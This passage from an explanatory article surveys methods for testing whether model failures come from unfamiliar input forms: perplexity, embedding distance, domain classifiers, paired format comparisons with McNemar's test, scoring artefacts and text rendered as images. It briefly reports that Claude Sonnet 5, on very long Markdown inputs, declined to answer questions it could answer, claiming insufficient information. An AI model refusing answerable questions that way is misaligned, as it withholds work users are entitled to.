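This is good evidence that the choice of documents caused the gain, but weaker evidence that their vocabulary did, because documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary probably share its topics and style as well. UCE does not measure word order or the facts a text states, and it failed to rank the corpora on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Most of the results come from models without post-training, which Kim and colleagues scored by the probability the models assigned to each answer option. The study does not show whether the effect persists after post-training.

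UCE has a more basic limit for Marissa's problem. It relies on word counts, which measure how familiar the wording is but not how familiar the text looks. The typed and rendered versions contain the same words and so have the same UCE, yet Qwen3-VL-8B did far worse on rendered problems.

### The model's own surprise

A language model gives every token in a text a probability, which makes it a measuring instrument for its own training. The surprisal of a token t is

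S(t) = −log₂ P(t | preceding tokens)

and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2 and the perplexity is 4. This needs no training data, only the model's probabilities for the tokens of the input, which some commercial services do not supply.

Surprisal can be high even when the training data covers similar inputs well. A random telephone number has high surprisal for a model trained on millions of telephone numbers, because nothing in the text determines the next digit. Entropy, the average surprisal under the model's predicted distribution at a given position, helps to separate this kind of unpredictability from thin coverage. Entropy and surprisal are both high for a random digit, but when a rare word appears where the model gave a common one high probability, as with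 "owl" in place of "own", entropy is low and surprisal is high.

Averages can also hide the part of an input that matters, because one misleading phrase barely changes the average over a long sentence. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tried to predict which sentences with idioms and metaphors a model would misread. The sentence's mean log-probability often gave no usable signal for larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

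Perplexity usually can't be computed for images. Models built like Qwen3-VL predict text tokens and assign no probabilities to the visual tokens they receive, so a photographed page has no perplexity.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, image or recording, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. If f(x) is the embedding of an input and x₁ to x_k are the k training examples closest to it, the average distance is

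d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖f(x) − f(x_j)‖

An investigator can interpret an input's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data only by comparing it with the same distance for ordinary training examples. The investigator calculates the distance for those examples, excluding each one from its own neighbours, and checks whether the new input is farther from its neighbours than nearly all of them are from theirs. This method works for pictures and speech as well as text, but it requires a sample of the training data.

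Measuring distance to a random sample of the training data can make rare kinds of input look absent. If one training picture in a million shows a certain kind of page, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. The embedding can also hide a gap. A network trained to match pictures with their meaning may place typed and handwritten copies of a sum close together, even if the model under study has trouble with handwriting. And if the nearest neighbours of a handwritten word problem are all transcription exercises, as they might be in FineVision, a short distance doesn't show whether the training data included examples of solving such problems.

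A version that needs less computation, the Mahalanobis distance, uses only the average embedding μ of the training data and a matrix C that describes how the embeddings vary: D(x)² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ). It works well when the training data forms a single cluster. If the data forms two separate clusters, such as typed pages and photographs, an input halfway between them is close to the average, so it gets a small distance even though it is far from every training example.

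### A classifier that separates training data from test data

An investigator can train a classifier to predict whether an input came from the training data or the new data, instead of choosing a distance measure. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the two sets.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, turn the classifier's output into a density ratio. They call the training data the reference set and the new data the shifted set. Bayes' rule gives

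p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [P(ref | x) / P(shift | x)] × [P(shift) / P(ref)]

The classifier estimates the first factor on the right, and the sizes of the two sets give the second. The overall probability of x, which is very hard to estimate for an image, cancels out. Suppose the classifier trains on 100,000 reference pictures and 50,000 new ones, and estimates a 10% chance that a given picture is a reference picture. The ratio is (0.1 / 0.9) × (50,000 / 100,000), or about 0.056, so the picture is about 18 times less likely under the reference distribution than under the new one.

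Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated pictures with a ratio below 0.2 as outside the range, or support, of the reference data. They rescaled the classifier's outputs so that predictions of 10% were right about 10% of the time, because overconfident outputs would distort the ratio. They split the data into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. A similar classifier can separate photographs from drawings before a retraining experiment.

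Whether an input falls inside or outside the range of the training data matters because the two kinds of failure have different causes. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A model may learn to use the setting as a clue, then fail when the proportions reverse, even though the training data included every combination of animal and setting. If every training picture was taken by day, a model may also fail on pictures taken at night, but because the training data contained no examples of them.

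Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a simple version of this for logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If training starts from the weights w_init, it ends at

ŵ = w_ref + (the part of w_init that the reference data never touches)

The reference data alone determines w_ref. If a feature is zero in every training picture, training never changes that feature's weight, just as it never changes the input vector of a token that does not occur. Earlier pretraining can therefore help outside the range of the later data, where its weights remain unchanged, but not inside it.

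Their tests on real images mostly gave the same result. They compared 55 pretrained models with models trained only on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and measured how much better the pretrained models did on new pictures than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. For sketches and other artistic renditions, this advantage was much larger on pictures outside ImageNet's range than on those inside it. But on ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs chosen to resemble the originals, there was little advantage in either group, and the best model gained only 1.80 points. The pictures that the classifier placed outside the range may not have differed from ImageNet in any way that affected accuracy.

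ImageNet is also the wrong reference for a question about pretraining, because some of those models were pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. A sketch can fall outside the range of ImageNet but well within the range of those web images. To find a gap in pretraining data, an investigator has to train the classifier on a sample of that data.

Even then, the cut-off does not distinguish inputs that are rare in the training data from inputs that are absent. If handwritten pages make up a thousandth of the training data, the ratio for the school whose uploads are all handwritten is about 0.001. That is far below 0.2, though the training data may contain millions of such pages. The classifier can also pick up differences irrelevant to the task, such as how the image files were compressed, so it is worth checking the images it scores as most distinctive before trusting the ratio.

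In synthetic experiments, researchers know the exact range of the training data, which nobody can define for data such as handwriting. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) describes models pretrained on random functions with coefficients between −1 and 1. Test coefficients between 0.5 and 1 are a shift within that range, and coefficients between 1 and 2 lie outside it. The paper's mathematical guarantees cover only shifts within the range.

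### When the training data is secret

For most leading commercial models, researchers have no sample of the training data to search or compare inputs with. They usually use an open corpus instead, as McCoy and colleagues did for their cipher counts. Because many developers train on web text, a phrase that is rare in several large web corpora is probably rare in an undisclosed training corpus too. This inference is weaker for specialised material such as worksheets, because a developer may have bought or generated material that the open web lacks.

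If a model's weights are public, researchers can look for traces of the training data in its internal features. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it turns an internal vector s for the musician into a vector o for the answer. The researchers looked for a single matrix W and vector b such that o ≈ Ws + b for all the musicians. This approximation tended to work well once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

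They then reversed the inference by training a program on OLMo-7B to predict how often a name occurs in the training data from how well the shortcut works. They tested it on GPT-J, whose public training data provides the true counts. Its predictions were within a factor of ten for 65% of the names, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained the program on GPT-J and tested it on OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Predictions of how often two names occur together were barely better than guessing the average.

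Individual estimates can be far off. The program estimated 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes, but the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, who had 27,094 occurrences, it estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Estimates like these might show that the data covers a whole field thinly, but they can't establish how often one phrase occurs.

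A sparse autoencoder gives a more general signal. It is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a combination of a few features from a long list, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If z holds the strengths of the features and D turns them back into a vector, then Dz is the reconstruction of x. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine two signs of an unfamiliar input into an energy score:

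F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by its usual size, s. The second term rises when rare features are active. Here p_i is the share of the autoencoder's training examples that activate feature i. A feature active in half of those examples adds nothing, and one active in 1% of them adds about 4.6 times its strength.

Suresh and colleagues tested the idea on a small model they had trained only on clean children's stories, so they knew its data contained no typing errors. With an error in every word, about 30% more features became active. With errors in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. The model read single characters, so the errors could not change how the text split into tokens.

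In Llama 3.1 8B, typing errors also activated more features, and errors in 5% of the words in MMLU questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. This is weaker evidence about coverage because Llama's training data surely contains many typing errors, and an error can split a word into more tokens, which gives more features a chance to become active. The autoencoder was also trained on a collection of chats, so inputs that are rare in its training data may not be rare in Llama's pretraining data. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 7.3 points when 5% of the words had errors, but by only another 6.1 points when the share rose to 75%. If unfamiliar spelling were the only cause, one would expect the larger increase in errors to lower accuracy more.

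Different measures can flag different texts as unusual. On the stories with typing errors in 20% of the words, the energy score's correlations with entropy and Mahalanobis distance were both below 0.09 in absolute value, so the measures flagged almost unrelated sets of texts.

### A bound that is true and rarely useful

It would be convenient to turn a distance directly into an expected error rate. The best-known attempt is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h with two possible answers, trained on a source domain S and used on a target domain T, they proved that

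ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error rate on the new data is at most the error rate on the old data, plus half the divergence between the old and new inputs, plus the lowest combined error any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve on both. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between the old and new data in how often two classifiers of that type disagree. It replaces the total variation distance, which can't be estimated reliably from samples.

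The last term, λ, covers concept shift. If nothing on a worksheet shows whether "1,250 km" uses British or German notation, no single classifier can be right in both countries, so λ can be large however similar the pages look.

Ben-David and colleagues show that a classifier trained to tell the domains apart can estimate this kind of divergence. If its average error rate on the two domains is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), and the bound uses half of that, 1 − 2e. Suppose a model has a 2% error rate on typed pages and a classifier can tell typed from handwritten pages with a 5% error rate. Even before adding λ, the bound on the model's error rate for handwriting is 0.02 + 0.90, or 92%, while guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%. If the classifier makes no errors, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Images are trivial to tell from typed text, yet GPT-5.2 solved about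 as many GSM8K problems from images as from text.

Estimating the divergence from m inputs per domain adds another term:

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension. If we take v to be 8 billion, about the number of parameters in a small language model, then with a million inputs from each domain this term alone is about 1,900, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 900 trillion inputs from each domain.

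λ is no easier to obtain, since it requires right answers from both domains and the best possible classifier. The theorem also concerns yes-or-no answers, whereas a language model writes text, and its pretraining error is an error in predicting tokens. Its practical value is as a reminder that a large distance permits a large error without requiring one.

### Predicting failures before they happen

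The coverage explanation can fairly be called circular if someone proposes it only after the failure. An investigator can avoid this by measuring distance first and using it to predict which inputs will fail. This requires choosing the measure, the reference corpus and the cut-off before running the model, then scoring every input, including those on which the model is likely to succeed. The measures agree so poorly that someone who tries five of them after seeing the results will probably find one that fits. If the model does as well on distant inputs as on near ones, the coverage explanation loses support.

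Mi and colleagues built a program that uses surprisal, entropy and two related quantities to estimate the risk of an error before the model writes its answer. They trained it on cases where they knew whether the model had been wrong. On five datasets of idioms, metaphors and figures of speech such as "Washington" for the US government, it predicted errors better than simple averages of the input's probability, with the clearest gains for small models. These quantities can therefore help predict failures, but high surprisal doesn't necessarily mean that similar sentences were rare in training. Surprisal depends on the model as well as the data, and it might be high because a sentence is hard.

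Kim and colleagues answer the charge more directly. UCE uses only word counts from the corpus and the benchmark, so no model's mistakes can influence it. It ranked the corpora correctly on ten benchmarks but failed on grammar and arithmetic, which shows that the explanation does not fit every result. Questions with rare wording can still be harder for other reasons. No measure of distance separates the two effects, but researchers can do so by comparing versions of the same question, which keeps the problem to be solved the same.

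## Comparing versions of one problem that differ only in form

A teacher could type Marissa's problem as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to judge true or false. If a model solves it as multiple choice but fails it as an open question, open questions may have been rare in its training data. An investigator can write a set of problems in both forms and compare the results problem by problem, without access to the model's weights or training data. The comparison can show that form affects the model's performance, but it can't show on its own that the training data is responsible, because several other causes produce the same result.

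### Other reasons why one version fails

| Other cause | Example with Marissa's problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is harder | It asks for feet per second, which adds a conversion | Count the steps that each version needs |
| The new version has lost information | A file converter dropped the length of the trail | See whether a person can solve it from the new version alone |
| The text splits into different tokens | Capital letters break "TRAIL" into several pieces | Try other edits that change the splitting as much |
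| The scorer can't read the answer | The model writes "six" and the scorer looks for "6" | Read a sample of the answers marked wrong |
| The model has memorised the original | The GSM8K wording and its answer are on the web | Change the numbers in both versions |
| The problem is too hard in any form | The distances have 30 digits each | Look at accuracy on the familiar version |

Memorisation is easy to overlook because it affects the version the model answers correctly. If a model recalls the answer 6 from the original wording, any rewording removes that help, and the drop in accuracy looks like sensitivity to form. Changing the trail length to 16 miles leaves Marissa 2 hours for the last 10 miles and makes the answer 5, so recalling the original answer no longer helps with either version.

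Different tokenisation is harder to separate from a coverage gap, because odd spacing or capitals can produce token sequences that are rare in the training data. If the tokeniser splits the text equally badly in a common layout and a rare one, and the model fails on both, the splitting is the more likely cause.

A problem that is too hard can hide an effect of form. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed up to 160 rules at once, and presented the rules in four formats. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its essays when there were 10 rules, but in none when there were 80, and no model followed all 80 in more than 1.9% of its essays. Counting perfect essays at 80 rules would therefore show little or no difference between formats even if format mattered, because almost no essays were perfect.

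### Building matched versions

Mechanical edits are the safest way to change a problem's form. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts for a question. The grammar varies the capitals in labels such as "Question" and "Answer", the characters after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of the answer options, but leaves the question itself unchanged. Evaluators often put a few solved examples before the question. Sclar and colleagues kept these examples and their order fixed because changing them can also affect accuracy.

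Turning a multiple-choice question into an open one requires rewriting, which can introduce errors. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used four language models to produce 11,842 questions in four forms: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open. They kept a question only if at least three of the models agreed that it would work without its answer options. One model then wrote each new version, two others reviewed it, and the fourth settled any disagreement between the reviewers. Each form came in three wordings, and a tested model had to answer at least two correctly to be credited with solving the question in that form.

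Human annotators then checked a sample of the rewritten questions and judged that 97.83% kept the original meaning but only 91.67% kept the original answer. About one rewritten question in twelve may therefore be graded against a wrong answer, which is enough to create an apparent gap of several points between two forms. An investigator with a few hundred problems can check by hand every problem on which the versions disagree.

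Eliav avoided both rewriting errors and memorisation by having a program invent facts about 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. The program wrote the same facts as plain text, prose, tables and Markdown, a simple markup that uses symbols such as # for headings. The versions differed in length, with the tables taking 37% more tokens than the plain text. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, reduced such differences by adding spaces until all versions of a prompt had the same number of characters, but the token counts still typically differed by about 4%.

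### Checking that the model understood the change

A model may fail a new version of a problem because it missed the instruction that makes that version different. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used a comprehension check to detect this. The model's answer to this much easier question depends on whether it has processed the change.

One of their tasks was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 28 is 30, and 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. If a model gives 29 as the number after 28, it is still using base 10, and its wrong sums are little evidence of whether it can add in base 9. If it gives 30 but still gets the sums wrong, the errors probably come from the addition and not from misreading the instruction.

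Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, all from 2023, on standard and altered versions of eleven tasks, including programming, chess and music. GPT-4 usually passed checks that it understood the altered versions, but it did worse on them than on the standard ones. In arithmetic, showing it up to 16 solved sums narrowed the gap but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

The two sums are not strictly matched versions, because changing the base changes the correct answer. They may also differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. But all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are fairly common in text, while bases 9 and 11 are rare but closer to base 10. It is hard to think of a measure by which bases 9 and 11 would both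 be harder than bases 8 and 16. As with common and rare ciphers, the result shows only a correlation between performance and presumed frequency.

Comprehension checks also work for changes of layout. An investigator can ask the model to repeat the question word for word, or to count the solved examples before it. A model that can't do this has trouble reading the prompt, so its score is weak evidence of how well it can do the task.

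### Testing the paired results

Suppose an investigator writes 200 problems in a common layout and in a rare one. The model solves 160 in the common layout (80%) and 144 in the rare one (72%). These invented results break down as follows:

| | Rare layout: right | Rare layout: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Common layout: right** | 138 | 22 |
| **Common layout: wrong** | 6 | 34 |

The model got the same result in both layouts on 172 problems, which therefore don't favour either layout. McNemar's test uses only the other 28. If layout made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour the common or the rare layout, like a coin toss. With b = 22 and c = 6, the test statistic is

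χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 28 = 9.14

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With so few problems, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 6, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

If the investigator ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from different sets of problems, the test would give a probability of about 6%, and the investigator might dismiss a real effect. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it compares each problem with itself, so differences in difficulty between problems no longer add noise.

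A low probability doesn't show that the effect is large. Here the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 13. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for a result like this, but any cause in the table of other explanations could still explain it.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt. Mehta ran every prompt five times, and the model gave at least two different answers to 42.3% of them. This variation adds disagreements in both directions, which makes McNemar's test less sensitive but does not favour either layout. Running each version several times and taking the majority answer reduces the variation. Comparing two sets of runs on the same version shows how much disagreement to expect when the form hasn't changed.

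Comparing the best and worst of many layouts exaggerates the effect of layout. Suppose ten layouts are equally good and, as in the example, the model answers 28 of the 200 problems correctly under only one of any two layouts. The best and worst scores will still typically differ by about 6 percentage points by chance. The investigator should either choose the two layouts in advance or test the best and worst again on new problems.

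Many evaluations skip these steps. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### How much formatting changes scores

Sclar and colleagues ran the best-known test of text formatting. They tested several models, all now old, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They sampled ten layouts for each task and measured the spread, which is the accuracy in the best layout minus the accuracy in the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, far below the often-quoted maximum of 76 points, which came from LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

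Even modest spreads can change which of two models looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other model had a 14.1% chance of leading by at least 2 points in a different layout. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant under McNemar tests.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between solved examples in the prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On a test of common sense, accuracy varied more for the larger Llama-3.1-70B (40 points) than for the 8B version (29.1 points).

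GPT-4o scored 78.59% on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 32.97% with "?". Its average over all 30 characters was 69.30%, so the worst case was far from typical. The question mark may also change more than the form of the prompt, because it has its own meaning and a model may treat it as part of the neighbouring text instead of as a boundary.

The remedy Su and colleagues tried supports this reading. Stating in the prompt which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. This gave the model no help with the questions themselves, so some of its errors probably came from failing to identify where one example ended and the next began, which is the kind of failure a comprehension check is meant to catch.

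Mehta's study shows how much can depend on the format of the answer. It put questions from seven benchmarks into five templates that asked for different kinds of output, such as a bare answer or a JSON object, a structured format that programs can read. For each model and benchmark, the Format Sensitivity Index is

FSI = max A(f) − min A(f)

where A(f) is accuracy with template f. A companion measure, the Parseability Sensitivity Index or PSI, does the same for the share of answers that the scoring program could read. These are the averages over the seven benchmarks:

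| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's accuracy varied by 76 points on average, but the share of its answers that the scorer could read also varied. When the template asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its answers with the marks that open a block of code. The scorer could read only 2.8% of the answers in that template and gave Phi-4 an accuracy of 0.7%. Mehta also limited responses to 24 tokens, so a model that started with an explanation could run out of tokens before it reached the answer.

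Across all models and templates, accuracy and readability correlated at 0.825. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the scorer counted every unreadable answer as wrong. The correlation doesn't show how many unreadable answers were right. Qwen-2.5-72B's 2.4-point spread between its best and worst templates may be mostly chance, since random variation would produce some spread even in a model that format didn't affect.

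### Errors made by the scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with twelve templates that varied the wording of the instructions, the labels on the options and the way of asking for an answer. They scored the results with rigid methods, which either compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options or extracted an answer from its text by fixed rules. They also had a language model read each response and judge whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

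On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings of the models became more stable too. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order. For the four open models, the average correlation between templates changed as follows:

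| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A good set of scoring rules can do as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rules could match equal formulas that were written differently, and the correlation across all seven models was 0.96 with either method.

On the multiple-choice tests, the rigid method used only the probabilities of the options, while the judge read an answer the model had written out. Some of the added stability may therefore come from letting the model write, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the judge.

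Hua and colleagues' results still weaken older claims about formatting. Sclar and colleagues based their main results on the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. But Hua and colleagues did not test unusual characters between solved examples, so their results don't settle how much of the effect that Su and colleagues found was real. Using a judge to score the outputs from Su and colleagues' study would help settle this.

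Some sensitivity to the template remained when people scored the answers. Hua and colleagues had annotators check one model's answers, under all twelve templates, to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 27% of the questions, the model answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. The figure was 48% for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of very hard science questions. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

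A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same between versions while many individual answers change, because about as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In a paired table, the two counts of problems answered correctly in only one version will then be similar. That pattern suggests a weak grasp of the questions more than an unfamiliar template, which should lower accuracy on many questions and raise it on few. Before attributing a single failure to an unusual layout, it helps to try the same problem in several ordinary layouts. If the answer changes between those too, the failure is weak evidence that the unusual layout was the cause.

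Newer models can still be sensitive to format when the input is very long. Eliav gave five models the invented facts and asked about individual details. With up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every format. At the next length, about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% with plain text and between 81.7% and 86.7% with the other formats. The plain version was the shortest, so length can't explain its lower score.

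Claude Sonnet 5 showed nearly the opposite pattern on the longest documents, of about 512,000 tokens. It scored 86.7% with plain text and 66.7% with either prose or Markdown. In three quarters of its wrong answers on the Markdown version, it refused to answer, saying it had insufficient information. Each score is based on 20 questions asked three times each, so the smaller differences in the study could easily be due to chance. If one format had been rare in training, we would expect lower scores with it on short documents too, and probably for both Claude models. The results suggest that the models struggled with the length, and that format affected how they failed.

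### From format to training exposure

If lack of exposure causes a format effect, models should do better on formats that are common in the training data than on rare ones. An investigator can rank the formats by frequency in an open corpus before testing the model. The studies of layout give little evidence that such a ranking would predict performance. Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, although models trained on similar web text should have similar preferences. Su and colleagues found that a line break worked well as a separator, as expected, but so did an exclamation mark. The "#" sign caused trouble even though it is common in Markdown. However, the relevant frequency may be how often the character separates exam questions, not how often it appears overall.

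Differences between multiple-choice and open questions are larger, but harder to interpret. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM4-9B solved 47.7% of the questions as multiple choice and 26.6% as open questions. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model can find it by eliminating the others. The model can also guess, and in the true-or-false form, random guessing would be credited with solving half of the questions. A gap between these forms therefore doesn't show that open questions were rare in training or that the model lacks the knowledge.

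Training can separate exposure from these differences, because the questions stay the same while the amount of practice with each form changes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B on several versions of their collection. In one, every question appeared in all four forms. In another, a random 30% of the questions did, and the rest appeared only as multiple choice. A control model saw the same number of training examples as this mixed version, but all of them were multiple choice. None of the test questions appeared in the training set in any form. The table gives the percentage of test questions solved:

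| Training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open | All four forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in four forms | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| All questions in four forms | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Training on multiple-choice questions improved performance on that form but barely improved it on the other three. The mixed version did better than the multiple-choice control on all three of those forms with no more training examples, so the amount of training does not explain the gain. The same experiment with Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. The share of questions it solved in all four forms rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with full training, but only to 6.8% with the multiple-choice control.

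This is good evidence that exposure to a form can improve performance in that form, but weaker evidence about what caused the original gap, because Liu and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data. A model may have seen many open questions in pretraining and still benefit from practice in answering them briefly. Presenting 10% of the questions in all four forms raised the share solved in every form from 12.1% to 16.2%, more than half of the gain from full training. That much improvement from so few questions suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge and learned to use it in more forms.

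Most of the gap remained after full training. GLM4-9B then solved 92.2% of the questions in at least one form but only 19.6% in all four. The larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% in all four without this training. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside collection of difficult tasks, full training raised accuracy on open questions only from 23.4% to 24.6%. The control fell to 22.3% on these but did best on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The benefit of practising a form seems to depend partly on how similar the new questions are to those in training.

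The most useful part of this design is the control, a second model given the same amount of training on the same problems in a familiar format. Without it, if fine-tuning on a suspect format improves the results, the gain could come from practice with the subject or from more training in general.

### Two test setups for ARC-AGI-3

A large difference in scores between two test setups can look like a format effect without being one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

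The two setups use the same games but differ in what the model can remember, so the gap in scores may not mean that the standard setup was unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this difference for the previous version of the model, which scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The standard setup supplies everything needed to solve each game, but a model that leaves something out of its notes has to work it out again. This is a case of lost information, which is listed in the table of other causes.

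GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings partly fit the lost-memory explanation. In the standard setup, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, while in the adapted setup it scored about 98% at both. This fits because extra reasoning would help most when the model has to reconstruct earlier work. But with reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2% in the standard setup, and lost memory doesn't obviously explain why that is higher than its score at low effort.

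The effect also appears outside OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the setup from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. That setup isn't a matched version of the standard one either, so the gain doesn't show what caused the lower score.

Training exposure could still play a part. If OpenAI trained Astra mostly with its earlier reasoning available, relying on short notes would be unusual for the model. To test this, an investigator would need to give the model the same record of its earlier work in both setups and change only how that record is presented. Any remaining gap would be an effect of form. The investigator could then train the model on the less familiar presentation, with a control like the one Liu and colleagues used, to see whether more exposure closes the gap.

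## Text shown as an image: unfamiliar look or modality effect?

When a model solves Marissa's problem as typed text but fails it as an image, the cause could be the modality or the image's less familiar look. Comparing typed text with only one kind of image can't separate the two. That requires at least two kinds of image with the same words, one that looks like common training data, such as a page in a standard font, and one that doesn't, such as a page in a decorative script.

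### Splitting the gap in two

Let T be a model's accuracy on typed text, F its accuracy on familiar-looking images and U its accuracy on unfamiliar-looking images. The total gap is

T − U = (T − F) + (F − U)

F − U is the gap between ordinary-looking and unfamiliar-looking images. Both versions are images, so modality can't explain it alone. The gap could come from the unfamiliar look or from letters that are harder to read. T − F is the gap between text and ordinary-looking images. It includes any modality effect, any remaining unfamiliarity in the ordinary image, and any difference in content between the two versions. A large T − F is therefore only weak evidence of a modality effect, while a value near zero is good evidence that any modality effect is small.

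In preliminary tests on MMLU reported in *VISTA-Bench*, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% with typed text, 68.5% with images of text in Arial and 64.5% with images in Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. About two thirds of the 11.5-point gap between typed text and Brush Script was therefore already present in Arial, a very common font. Small letters may account for some of the gap, because the images used 16-point type and accuracy rose with 32- to 48-point type, though never to the level of typed text. On the full benchmark, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had almost no gap in standard fonts but a 9.2-point gap in Brush Script, so nearly all of its gap came from the look of the letters.

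### Real pages and rendered pages

Sun and colleagues used real documents as the familiar images. For QASPER, the questions about scientific papers, they gave models pages from the original PDFs and also images rendered from the papers' plain text. If models learn from many PDFs, the real pages should look more familiar. The appendix gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | Text (T) | Real pages (F) | Rendered pages (U) | T − F | F − U | T − U |
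|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
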